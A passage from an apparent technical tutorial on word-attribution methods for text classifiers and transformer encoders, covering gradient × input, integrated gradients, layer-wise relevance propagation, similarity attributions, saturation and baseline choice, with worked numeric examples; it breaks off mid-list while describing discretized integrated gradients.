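Gradient × input avoids these problems by giving every absent word a score of zero. That is correct when the baseline is the empty document, which also lacks the word, but it can leave a prediction unexplained. Suppose a classifier computes the logit for "male" as 2 minus 5 times the number of female pronouns. For a note without such pronouns, the logit is 2 and every word scores zero. The signed sensitivity of −5 shows that adding "she" or "her" would have reversed the prediction, which is the useful explanation.

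Absent words also matter for understanding how a prediction could change. In document A, adding "walking" has a larger effect than adding "ventilator", but gradient × input gives both words the same score.

One compromise is to compare the document with a specific alternative. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), which concerns images, multiplies the gradient by the difference between two inputs instead of by the input. A word missing from one document can then receive a score if the other contains it. The paper evaluates the gradient at the alternative input and takes the absolute value, which removes the sign, so an analyst who needs the direction has to skip that last step.

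The slope is −1.000 at document A and −0.420 at A with "walking" added. The actual change, −0.762, lies between them. When two documents differ by one word, running the model on both gives the exact change with less effort. The gradient is more useful when they differ by many words, because it divides the change among the words.

### How large a step is one word?

With TF-IDF, a word's value $t_i$ is its count multiplied by its inverse-document-frequency factor, $\text{idf}_i$, which stays fixed after training. Adding one occurrence therefore raises $t_i$ by $\text{idf}_i$ instead of 1, and deleting every occurrence lowers it by $t_i$. The first-order estimates are $\text{idf}_i$ times the sensitivity for the addition and $-t_i$ times the sensitivity for the deletion.

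The correction extends the straight line further for rare words, which have larger factors. If "walking" appeared in half of the documents, its factor would be 0.69, and adding it to document A would change the logit by −0.60, reasonably close to the estimate of −0.69. If it appeared in 1 percent of the documents, its factor would be 4.61 and the estimate would be −4.61, but the actual change would be only −1.00, because the hidden unit can't fall below zero. The second estimate is 6.6 times as large as the first, while the actual change is only 1.7 times as large. The corrected score has the right units, but it can greatly exaggerate the importance of rare words.

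Many TF-IDF programs also divide the whole vector by its length, so that $z = t/\lVert t\rVert$. Adding one word then shrinks the entries of all the others. A sensitivity with respect to $z_i$ misses this because it holds the other entries fixed. The corrected first-order estimate multiplies the gradient $g$ by the complete change in the input:

$$\Delta_i \approx g\cdot(z^{\text{new}} - z) = \frac{s_i\,g_i}{n_i} + \left(\frac{\lVert t\rVert}{n_i} - 1\right) g\cdot z.$$

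Here $s_i$ is the step, either $\text{idf}_i$ or $-t_i$, and $n_i = \sqrt{\lVert t\rVert^2 + 2s_it_i + s_i^2}$ is the vector's length after the edit. The first term is the effect of the word itself, and the second is the effect of rescaling everything else. The product $g\cdot z$ is the same for all words, so scoring the vocabulary still takes only one backward pass. The formula fails if the edit leaves an empty document, since $n_i$ is then zero.

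If document A uses this normalisation and every factor is 1, adding "ventilator" reduces the value of "pressor" from 1 to 0.707.

| Edit to normalised document A | Sensitivity alone | Corrected estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second "pressor" | +0.630 | 0 | 0 |
| Add "ventilator" | +0.815 | +0.392 | +0.376 |
| Add "walking" | −1.000 | −0.892 | −0.838 |

Adding a second "pressor" has no effect because the document's vector still points in the same direction. Adding one word to a long note barely changes the vector's length, so the rescaling of other entries usually matters much less than in a short text.

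### A measure designed for discrete inputs

Montaño and Palmer (2003), in *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, proposed a method that works with both continuous and discrete inputs and uses no derivatives. They argued that a partial derivative has little practical meaning for a binary variable. For an input with many values, their method sorts the examples by that input, divides them into about 30 groups, and calculates the slope of the mean output from each group to the next. It then averages these slopes, weighting each by the distance it covers. For an input that is 0 or 1, the score is simply

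$$\bar y_{(x_i=1)} - \bar y_{(x_i=0)},$$

the mean output for examples with the feature minus the mean output for those without it.

The weighted average can miss an effect, though this isn't obvious from the formula for many values. The intermediate groups cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last groups divided by the distance between them, so an effect that rises and then falls by the same amount scores zero. Montaño and Palmer also recommend plotting the relationship, which would reveal such a case.

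They tested the method on four simulated data sets, each with 1,000 records and three inputs. The first input had no effect, the second a moderate effect and the third the strongest. For discrete inputs, they compared the scores with two standard measures of association between each input and the output, the phi coefficient (a correlation for binary variables) and the V coefficient (which allows more categories).

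| Inputs | Input | Association in the data | Mean derivative | Numeric sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | first | 0.013 | −0.016 | 0.013 |
| Binary | second | 0.378 | 0.338 | 0.378 |
| Binary | third | 0.606 | 0.527 | 0.606 |
| Three categories | first | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Three categories | second | 0.418 | 0.764 | 0.401 |
| Three categories | third | 0.636 | 0.942 | 0.611 |

Numeric sensitivity matches the associations much more closely, but both methods rank the inputs correctly. The derivative scores came closer to misranking inputs in an earlier experiment in Montaño Moreno's doctoral thesis, *Redes Neuronales Artificiales aplicadas al Análisis de Datos* (2002). For inputs with three categories, the second and third inputs had almost equal derivative scores (0.756 and 0.766), although their associations with the output were 0.380 and 0.593.

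The comparison favours numeric sensitivity by design. For binary variables, phi is the difference between the output's mean when the input is 1 and its mean when the input is 0, multiplied by the ratio of the input's standard deviation to the output's. If the two standard deviations are equal and the network has learned the two means, numeric sensitivity equals phi. The match confirms that the network fits the data, but not that the score describes how the network uses each input.

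With three categories, the two methods also make different comparisons. Montaño and Palmer represent each input by two binary variables, both zero for the first category. The derivative for one variable holds the other fixed, so it approximates the effect of moving from the first category to another. Numeric sensitivity compares one category with the other two combined. For the second input, the derivatives were 0.278 and 0.486. If the three categories are equally common and the slopes are constant, numeric sensitivity should be 0.278 − 0.243 = 0.035 and 0.486 − 0.139 = 0.347. The reported values were 0.040 and 0.361, so most of the apparent disagreement between the methods comes from the choice of comparison. The same calculation is less accurate for the third input.

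For text, the main problem is that documents with a word differ from documents without it in many other ways. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "pressor" is present and 0 otherwise, and ignores "ventilator". If 90 percent of the documents with "ventilator" contain "pressor", but only 10 percent of the others do, "ventilator" receives a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though adding or removing it would not change the output. Montaño and Palmer simulated inputs with correlations of at most 0.35, so they did not test the method under such conditions.

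The method needs only one forward run per document, however large the vocabulary is, and it works with random forests. It could quickly show which words accompany high predictions, as long as nobody reads the result as the effect of editing a document.

### What do exact changes cost?

In the clinical pipeline, measuring the exact effect of every one-word change requires running about 71,000 edited versions of each patient's notes. Computing the derivatives takes one forward and one backward pass per patient.

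The actual gap is smaller because a one-word edit changes only one input. Without length normalisation, a program can save the encoder's 800 weighted sums, adjust them for the edited word, and rerun only what follows. For the classifier that predicts death in hospital, each edit then takes about 280,000 multiplications, and the whole vocabulary takes about 20 billion per patient. That is around 350 times as many as the backward pass needs, but a modern graphics processor can handle it. If a patient's notes contain 2,000 distinct words, deleting each in turn takes fewer than 0.6 billion multiplications. The amount of computation is therefore a weak reason to report only derivatives for a pipeline of this size, but a better one for a large encoder that must process the entire text again after every edit.

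An analyst can also combine gradients with other methods. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with banks' forecasting models, suggests using gradients for continuous inputs and Shapley values for discrete ones. For text, an analyst can use gradients to choose which absent words to test and then measure their effects exactly. Words in the document should be measured without this screening, because it can miss important ones. In document A, a shortlist of the two words with the highest sensitivities would contain "walking" and "ventilator" and omit "pressor", the word with the largest effect.

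Even the exact effects of one-word changes don't add up when words interact. Removing "pressor" from document A changes the logit by −1.142 and adding "ventilator" changes it by +0.677, which sum to −0.465. Making both edits together changes it by +0.013, because "ventilator" has a larger effect once "pressor" is gone. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) treats words as present or absent and measures such interactions with a discrete second derivative, the change in one word's effect when another word is added. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) notes that a linear estimate can't account for these interactions, and that considering larger groups of simultaneous changes quickly requires too much computation. A vocabulary of 71,001 words has 2.5 billion pairs, so exact tests of combinations have to start from a short list.

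## How is it done with encoders that read tokens in order?

A bag of words gives the encoder one number per vocabulary word, so each word has one derivative. Most current pipelines use a transformer instead, either a general language model such as BERT or a sentence-embedding model built on one. Developers freeze its weights and train a small classifier on its output. The chain rule still works, but it gives a vector of several hundred derivatives for each position in the text, which the analyst has to reduce to a score for each word.

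### From text to tokens to one vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The encoder then looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. To represent word order, BERT adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

Each layer then updates the vector at every position, using information from the others. It does this mainly through attention, which replaces a position's vector with a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from all the positions. The layer also computes the weights from the text, by scoring how well each pair of positions matches and applying a softmax to the scores.

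After the last layer, pooling reduces the vectors to a single dense representation $R$. Mean pooling averages them; another common method keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. The choice can matter a lot. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) compared BERT's similarity scores with human ratings of sentence pairs. On a general benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.20 with the marker's vector and 0.47 with mean pooling. But on biomedical sentences, the marker's vector did better, with 0.64 against 0.55 for mean pooling.

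### Reducing a vector to one number

Looking up a token's vector is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for every other token. Let $x_{tv}$ be the entry for token $v$ at position $t$, and let $m_v$ be that token's vector in the table. The embedding at position $t$ is then

$$e_t = \sum_v x_{tv}\, m_v.$$

If $g_t$ is the gradient of the logit $u$ with respect to $e_t$, the chain rule gives

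$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_{tv}} = m_v \cdot g_t.$$

For the token actually at position $t$, $m_v$ is $e_t$, so the derivative with respect to that token's one-hot entry is $e_t \cdot g_t$. Because the entry is 1, this is also the entry's gradient × input.

The one-hot vectors of a text add up to its bag of words, so this score is the direct counterpart of the earlier one. If an encoder ignored order and just added up the token vectors, $e_t \cdot g_t$ would equal the sensitivity to the token's count, and summing it over all the token's occurrences would give count times sensitivity. *ABLE* (2026) uses the same dot product to measure how each token of a multiple-choice question affects the log-probability of each answer.

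Another common reduction is the length (L2 norm) of the gradient, $\lVert g_t \rVert$. This is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the embedding moves. It has no sign and doesn't use the token's own vector. In the encoder that adds up token vectors, every position has the same gradient, so the length can't rank the words.

Suppose a note contains only "ventilator removed", and the logit is for death in hospital. With two-dimensional embeddings and made-up gradients, the two reductions rank the words differently:

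| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Dot product | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ventilator | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| removed | (0.5, −1) | (1.2, 0.9) | −0.3 | 1.5 |

By dot product, "ventilator" has the larger effect and raises the logit, while "removed" lowers it slightly. By length, "removed" scores almost three times as high as "ventilator", because a different word in its place could change the logit a lot. If "needed" had the vector (1, 1), its dot product in that position would be 2.1, so replacing "removed" with "needed" would raise the logit by about 2.4, though this is only a first-order estimate, as with any whole-word change. Experiments are needed to determine which reduction is better at finding influential words.

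The dot product has its own weakness, because it depends on where the embedding space has its zero. If we add (0, 1) to every vector in the table and the network subtracts it again as its first step, every prediction and gradient stays the same, but the score for "removed" changes from −0.3 to +0.6. The estimate for the replacement is still 2.4, because the shift cancels in the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The model never receives a position with no token in it, so its predictions can't determine what a zero vector should mean.

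BERT normalises the sum of the word and position vectors immediately, so doubling that sum doesn't change the output. The dot product of the sum with its gradient is therefore almost zero for every token. An analyst has to use the word's vector alone, and even then its score is just the negative of the score for the vectors added to it.

### Pieces, markers and repeated words

A tokenizer might split "vasopressin" into "vaso", "press" and "in". If their dot products are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the word's score is 0.6 as a sum but 0.2 as an average. An unsplit word with a score of 0.4 would rank below "vasopressin" by the sum and above it by the average. The sum fits the idea of a contribution because it estimates the pieces' combined effect. Gradient lengths can't cancel, so summing them favours words with many pieces, which are often rare. The scores should also be recorded under the full word,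 so that the "press" in "vasopressin" doesn't count towards "press" in the newspaper sense.

Special markers also receive scores. Vasileiou and Eberle used the starting marker's vector as BERT's output and found that the pairing of nouns with the marker that separates sentences was among the strongest positive influences on similarity. A word list can reasonably leave such markers out, but it should report how much of the total they received. Encoders also have a maximum input length, which is 512 tokens for BERT, and words beyond it receive no score. An average patient's notes in the clinical study would far exceed this limit.

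For a dataset-wide ranking, we can first add up a word's scores within each document:

$$c_{jw} = \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} e_t \cdot g_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ of document $j$. We then take the root mean square of these totals over the documents, as for a bag of words. It matters that we add the scores before squaring, because an encoder that reads tokens in order can score the same word differently at each occurrence. For example, if "no" scores −0.6 in "no fever" and +0.6 in "no response", the document's total is zero and "no" seems irrelevant. Squaring the two scores, adding them and taking the root would give 0.85. If a word ranks very differently under the two methods, its effect depends on its context, and it is better to report it with its neighbours.

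This ranking leaves out absent words and favours frequent ones, as gradient × input does for a bag of words. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies forecasting models, uses an input's mean absolute relevance as a proxy for its mean squared derivative. The two measures can rank inputs differently.

A token's score also differs from the effect of deleting it. *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure* (2026) notes that losing a word from a TF-IDF query affects only that word's coordinate, whereas an embedding model has to encode the remaining tokens again. Deletion changes every other token's context and often its position.

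### Which words make two texts similar?

Search systems often compare two texts without a classifier, using the dot product of their representations, $s = R(a)\cdot R(b)$. If $b$ is fixed, $R(b)$ acts as the weights of a linear classifier, so the usual methods can score the words of $a$. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) uses integrated gradients to score the tokens of a search query. It averages each token's score over the top-ranked documents and treats tokens with low or negative averages as candidates for rewording.

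These scores don't show which words in $b$ a word in $a$ matched. For this reason, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, argue that similarity needs second-order methods, which score pairs. An encoder that adds up token vectors illustrates the difference. For the texts "mild pain" and "severe ache", the contribution of each pair is the dot product of its two vectors:

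| | ache (1.5, 0.5) | severe (0.5, −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| mild (0, 1) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The four entries add up to the similarity, 3.5. The single score for "mild", −0.5, doesn't show that "mild" clashes with "severe" and weakly matches "ache".

For a nonlinear encoder, the corresponding score uses the Jacobians of both texts:

$$A_{ij} = a_i\, b_j \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k(a)}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial R_k(b)}{\partial b_j}.$$

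The indices $i$ and $j$ run over the coordinates of all the token embeddings, so adding up the entries for two positions gives one number per pair of tokens. As with gradient × input, the scores need not add up to the output. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, correct this in three steps:

1. They choose a reference text made of padding tokens and subtract its representation from every other representation, so that any text has zero similarity to the reference.
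2. They compare texts by dot product instead of cosine similarity, which would divide by the reference's length of zero.
3. They replace each Jacobian with its average over $N$ points between the reference and the text, and each embedding with its difference from the reference.

As $N$ grows, the sum of all the pair scores approaches the similarity. The first two steps change the model, so it needs fine-tuning. The best adjusted model had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the best unadjusted one. However, RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.861 to 0.777 when it was adjusted.

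The number of points needed depends heavily on the layer. In the best model, 50 points were enough to attribute the similarity to the layer 9 vectors with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 points, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to converge even at 2,500. The accurate scores in this model are therefore for vectors deep inside the encoder, not for the input words. Möller and colleagues argue that these vectors still correspond to the tokens and their contexts. Opitz and colleagues are more cautious about vectors from the last layer, because each contains so much information from the others that it is no longer tied to the word at its position. In the RoBERTa model, however, the error for the input embeddings fell to about 0.01.

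Across 1,000 test pairs, 38 percent of the scores at layer 11 were negative, so mismatches count as well as matches. The top 5 percent of token pairs accounted for 77 percent of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 percent of the token pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points. A short list of matching words may therefore misrepresent an individual comparison.

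A follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), presents an exact version that keeps the original model's accuracy and an approximation for unmodified models. It also finds that the models mostly ignore negation, so the first paper's example, in which the model correctly linked "not … good" with "bad", was not typical. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any differentiable model with two encoders, including those that match captions with images.

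Pair scores take far more computation than classifier scores. Opitz and colleagues count two backward passes per coordinate of the representation, one for each text. With 768 coordinates, that is 1,536 passes, or 76,800 when averaging over 50 points. Scoring one text against a fixed second text takes a single pass.

*Xetrieval* (2026) uses sparse features rather than token pairs as its units of explanation. It breaks a dense representation down into features that can be described in words, which helps explain what the representation contains but not which tokens produced it.

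### Relevance rules for attention

Attention and normalisation cause problems for gradient × input. Attention multiplies weights by values, and gradient × input credits each factor with the full product, as in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$. Normalisation has the opposite effect, making the scores of its inputs add up to almost zero, as in the first step of BERT.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. It starts with the output's value and divides each unit's share among the unit's inputs, aiming to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for every part of a transformer:

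- In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its weight times its value.
- A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes its share back unchanged.
- A product of an attention weight and a value gives half its share to each factor, so a share of 4 becomes 2 and 2.
- Normalisation treats its divisor as a constant and passes each coordinate's share straight back.
- The softmax uses a first-order expansion. If input $x_i$ produces weight $s_i$ and the weights receive shares $\rho_j$, the input receives $x_i(\rho_i - s_i\sum_j \rho_j)$.

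For softmax inputs of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. If the first weight receives a share of 1, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.238 and the second gets nothing. The remaining 0.762 goes to a constant term, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and gives the whole share to the values, so a word gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere. If "no" matters mainly because it reduces the attention paid to "infection", CP-LRP can miss most of its effect.

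Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. They replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means the ranking separates influential tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

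| Method | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP does best on both tasks and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Gradient × input is barely better than chance on this model, but this may not hold for smaller encoders. In a question-answering test on another model, Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top token was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for gradient × input. That test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the model may also use words outside the answer.

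*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP programs for transformers applied the rules only in the attention blocks, so poor results in older comparisons may not reflect the full method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls for assigning relevance to positions as well as tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the graph of operations that differentiation software already records, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each model.

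Relevance propagation also works for pairs of texts. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced this version, called BiLRP, which replaces the two Jacobians with relevance scores. Vasileiou and Eberle tested it on a BERT model trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, where the correct explanation is the matching nouns. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with that explanation, compared with 0.67 for comparing the token embeddings directly and 0.62 for the product of Jacobians and embeddings. Some of BiLRP's shortfall from 1 may be due to the model, which hadn't learned to count perfectly.

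### Holding the nonlinear parts fixed

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes the idea of treating parts of the network as constants further. The method runs a language model on a text, then fixes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factors of the activation functions at the values they had in that run. Everything that remains is linear in the input embeddings. Differentiating this version gives a matrix $J_t^+$ for each position, and together the matrices reproduce the model's output vector $y$:

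$$y = \sum_t J_t^+ e_t.$$

Golden tested this on several families of open models, including a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

Fixing the nonlinear part gives a sum that matches the output, but it doesn't correctly describe how the output responds to a change. Take the activation function $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, whose output at $x = 2$ is 1.762. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.881, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly 1.762. The true derivative is 1.091, which gives 2.182 when multiplied by 2. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output becomes 1.871. The true derivative predicts this to three decimals, whereas the fixed version predicts 1.850. Golden notes that the matrices are valid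 only for the text at which they were computed and can be very different a short distance away.

For a linear classifier on such a model's output, the contribution of token $t$ is $v \cdot J_t^+ e_t$, where $v$ contains the class's weights. One backward pass through the fixed network gives this number for every token, without building the full matrices. The contributions add up to the logit minus the classifier's bias. Golden's method relies on linear layers without bias terms, which many open language models use. Encoders such as BERT have bias terms, so part of the logit comes from the biases rather than from any word.

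Word scores can sum exactly to the output without dividing it correctly among the words. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is 6 at (3, 2). Fixing $x_1$ credits all 6 to $x_2$, fixing $x_2$ credits it all to $x_1$, and AttnLRP's rule would credit 3 to each. All three divisions sum to 6, so choosing between them needs a separate justification. Golden's method fixes the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, so it doesn't explain how the text produced those weights.

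Changing the tokens is a more direct check. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) uses integrated gradients to score the reasoning text that a model writes before it embeds a query. The paper cautions that these scores alone don't establish that a token determines which result the search returns. It therefore takes tokens that rank in the top five for both a correct and an incorrect result, replaces their embeddings with a padding token's, and recomputes the retrieval scores.

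## Why can a small derivative hide a large effect, and what corrects it?

In document A, the derivative for "pressor" gives only 0.630 of the word's true effect of 1.142, because its hidden unit is on a flat part of the sigmoid. This flattening, known as saturation, can leave a decisive word with a derivative close to zero.

### Saturated units

The slope of a sigmoid unit, $R(1-R)$, is at most 0.25, at $R = 0.5$, and falls towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1. Suppose document A repeats "pressor", and each mention raises its value by 1:

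| Value of "pressor" | Output of first unit | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | Loss in logit if every mention is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 1.142 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.106 | 0.212 | 1.446 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 1.493 |

Each mention increases the word's total effect, yet gradient × input falls from 0.630 to 0.044.

In a deeper network, the backward pass multiplies by the activation function's slope at every layer. Seven sigmoid layers contribute a factor of at most $0.25^7$, about 0.00006, so the derivatives stay sizeable only if large weights compensate. Rectified linear units have a slope of exactly zero for negative inputs, so they pass no gradient back for those inputs.

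In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found widespread saturation in an image classifier. They scaled the pixels of thirty randomly chosen images from zero up to their actual values and recorded the probability of the predicted class. The probability levelled off for every image, in most cases by a fifth of full intensity. The logits and hidden-layer outputs levelled off too, so differentiating the logit instead of the probability does not remove the problem. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with high derivatives lay outside the camera. Blacking out areas to the left of the camera and above it raised the probability from 0.994 to 0.997.

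Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that derivatives saturate only after the network has learned a feature well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, the features that the network has learned best are the most likely to have small derivatives.

### Confident predictions

The softmax adds a second source of saturation. When a two-class classifier gives a class a probability of 0.9999, the factor $p(1-p)$ that turns logit sensitivities into probability sensitivities is about 0.0001, so the prediction looks insensitive to every word.

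Over a whole dataset, this factor can change how the words rank. Suppose "morgue" has a logit sensitivity of 4 in a tenth of the documents, "cad" has a logit sensitivity of 0.5 in another tenth, and both have zero sensitivity elsewhere. The classifier's probability is 0.99 throughout the first tenth and 0.5 throughout the second. The root-mean-square sensitivity of the logit is then eight times as high for "morgue" as for "cad", but that of the probability is about three times as high for "cad" as for "morgue".

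A sensitivity score computed from the probability mostly reflects documents near the decision boundary. It is useful for finding words that could change an uncertain prediction, but it can hide the words that made the classifier confident. Using logits removes the factor $p(1-p)$ but not the effect of saturation in the hidden units, so documents that leave those units in the middle of their range still contribute more to the score.

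### Redundant words

Two words can also hide each other. In an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the output is

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a note contains "autopsy", "morgue" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. When both words are present, the derivative of the output with respect to each word is zero. Deleting either word alone also leaves the output at 1, so rerunning the model without each word in turn misses the effect too. Only deleting both, which changes the output to 0, reveals that the prediction depends on them.

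Suppose 5 percent of notes contain both words and the rest contain neither. Gradient × input gives both words a score of zero in every note, because either the derivative or the input value is zero. The root mean square of the plain sensitivities is 0.97, but it comes entirely from notes without the words.

Redundant words can still rank high. In the clinical study, "expired", "autopsy" and "morgue" all reached the top ten of the bag-of-words model for the same patient. A ranking compares words within one note, and the derivatives of all the words may shrink together if the output has flattened.

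Attention can create redundancy inside an encoder. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how removing one attention score shifts the weight to another position with similar content. Suppose "infection" occurs twice, each time with an attention score of 5 and a value of 1, and a third position has a score and a value of 0. The attention output is 0.997. Removing one of the high scores lowers it only to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0. The derivative is 0.002 with respect to either high score and 0.498 with respect to each occurrence's value, so gradients give "infection" credit for its content but almost none for attracting attention.

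### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the slope at the document with the average slope on the way there from a baseline. Let $z'$ be the baseline, and move in a straight line from it to the document $z$:

$$z(\alpha) = z' + \alpha(z - z'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

By the chain rule, the logit changes along this line at the rate

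$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,u(z(\alpha)) = \sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_i}(z(\alpha)).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$u(z) - u(z') = \sum_i \underbrace{(z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial u}{\partial z_i}(z(\alpha))\,d\alpha}_{\text{score of word } i}.$$

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the document's logit and the baseline's, a property called completeness. It holds for networks of sigmoid or rectified linear units, but not for random forests.

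In practice, a program averages the slope at a few points. For document A with an empty baseline, the midpoints of five equal steps give these slopes for "pressor":

| $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.485 | 1.373 | 1.180 | 0.952 | 0.730 | 1.144 |

The average is within 0.2 percent of the true change, 1.142. The sum printed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the end of each step instead of the midpoint. With five steps, that gives 1.052, which is too low because the slope falls along the path. The paper reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent, and it recommends comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference and adding steps if the two differ. Each step takes one backward pass.

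Completeness fixes the sum of the word scores but not how it is divided among the words. In document B, "ventilator" scores 1.155 and "walking" scores −0.924, which add up to the logit of 0.231, but deleting "ventilator" would lower the logit by only 0.993. Over both documents, the root-mean-square scores are 0.817 for "ventilator", 0.808 for "pressor" and 0.654 for "walking", whereas gradient × input ranked "pressor" last.

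The method gives "autopsy" and "morgue", the redundant pair, a score of 0.5 each. As both words rise together from 0 to 1, the output climbs during the first half of the path and then stays flat. A path that added "autopsy" first would give it the whole score and "morgue" none. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

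The opposite case is a unit that needs both "chest" and "pain" and outputs the smaller of their values. If those values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the whole output to "chest", because its value is smaller all along the path. Shapley values would give each word half. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only one word, whereas *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice somewhat subjective. If the purpose is to find every word that the prediction needs, the equal split is better.

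Integrated gradients can explain a probability too, but the scores are then hard to compare between documents. Shrikumar and colleagues show why with an example in which the values of two features add up to the logit. With values of 50 and 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first feature contributes 0.5. With values of 100 and 100, the features share the same rise and contribute 0.25 each, so the first feature's score halves even though its effect on the logit doubles. They therefore recommend explaining the logit.

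### The choice of baseline

For a bag of words, the empty document is not the only reasonable baseline. The scores for document A look very different if the path starts at document B:

| Word | From the empty document | From document B |
|---|---|---|
| pressor | 1.142 | 0.898 |
| ventilator | 0 | −0.911 |
| walking | 0 | 0.924 |
| Total | 1.142 | 0.911 |

With B as the baseline, the absence of "walking" raises the predicted risk and the absence of "ventilator" lowers it. Both columns are correct, but they measure effects relative to different baselines.

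Scores computed against a single baseline document can depend on that document's peculiarities, so an analyst can average them over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to the classifier's output for the document being explained minus its average output for the baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions like the choice of baseline, and that anyone who publishes scores should report those assumptions.

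Encoders that read tokens have no obvious empty input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a vector of zeros for each token, though it acknowledges that this is not a valid text. It argues that training leaves unimportant words with short vectors, so a vector of zeros represents a word with no importance. This argument is weak for an encoder such as BERT, where the position of zero in the embedding space is partly arbitrary.

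Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, also warns against using the vector of the padding token, which fills up short texts, as a baseline. That vector isn't trained to represent missing information, so it might lie close to the vector of a real word. He recommends the mask token, which replaces random words when BERT-like encoders are trained. In his experiments on sentiment classifiers, switching from padding to masks greatly improved integrated gradients. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the same baseline for a model trained with masks, and notes that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such trained baseline.

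### Paths through inputs that are not texts

The input halfway between the empty document and document A contains half a mention of "pressor", which no real document can contain. This doesn't affect the score when there is only one word, because completeness fixes it. With several words, the scores may depend on how the classifier behaves on such unreal inputs.

If each word is either absent (0) or present (1), two classifiers with outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ agree on all four possible documents. For the document with both words, integrated gradients give the words scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first classifier, but 2/3 and 1/3 for the second. Shapley values are the same for both classifiers because they use only the outputs for those four documents.

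For token embeddings, the straight line from a baseline to a word passes through vectors that belong to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their method works backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Search the current word's nearest neighbours for an anchor word.
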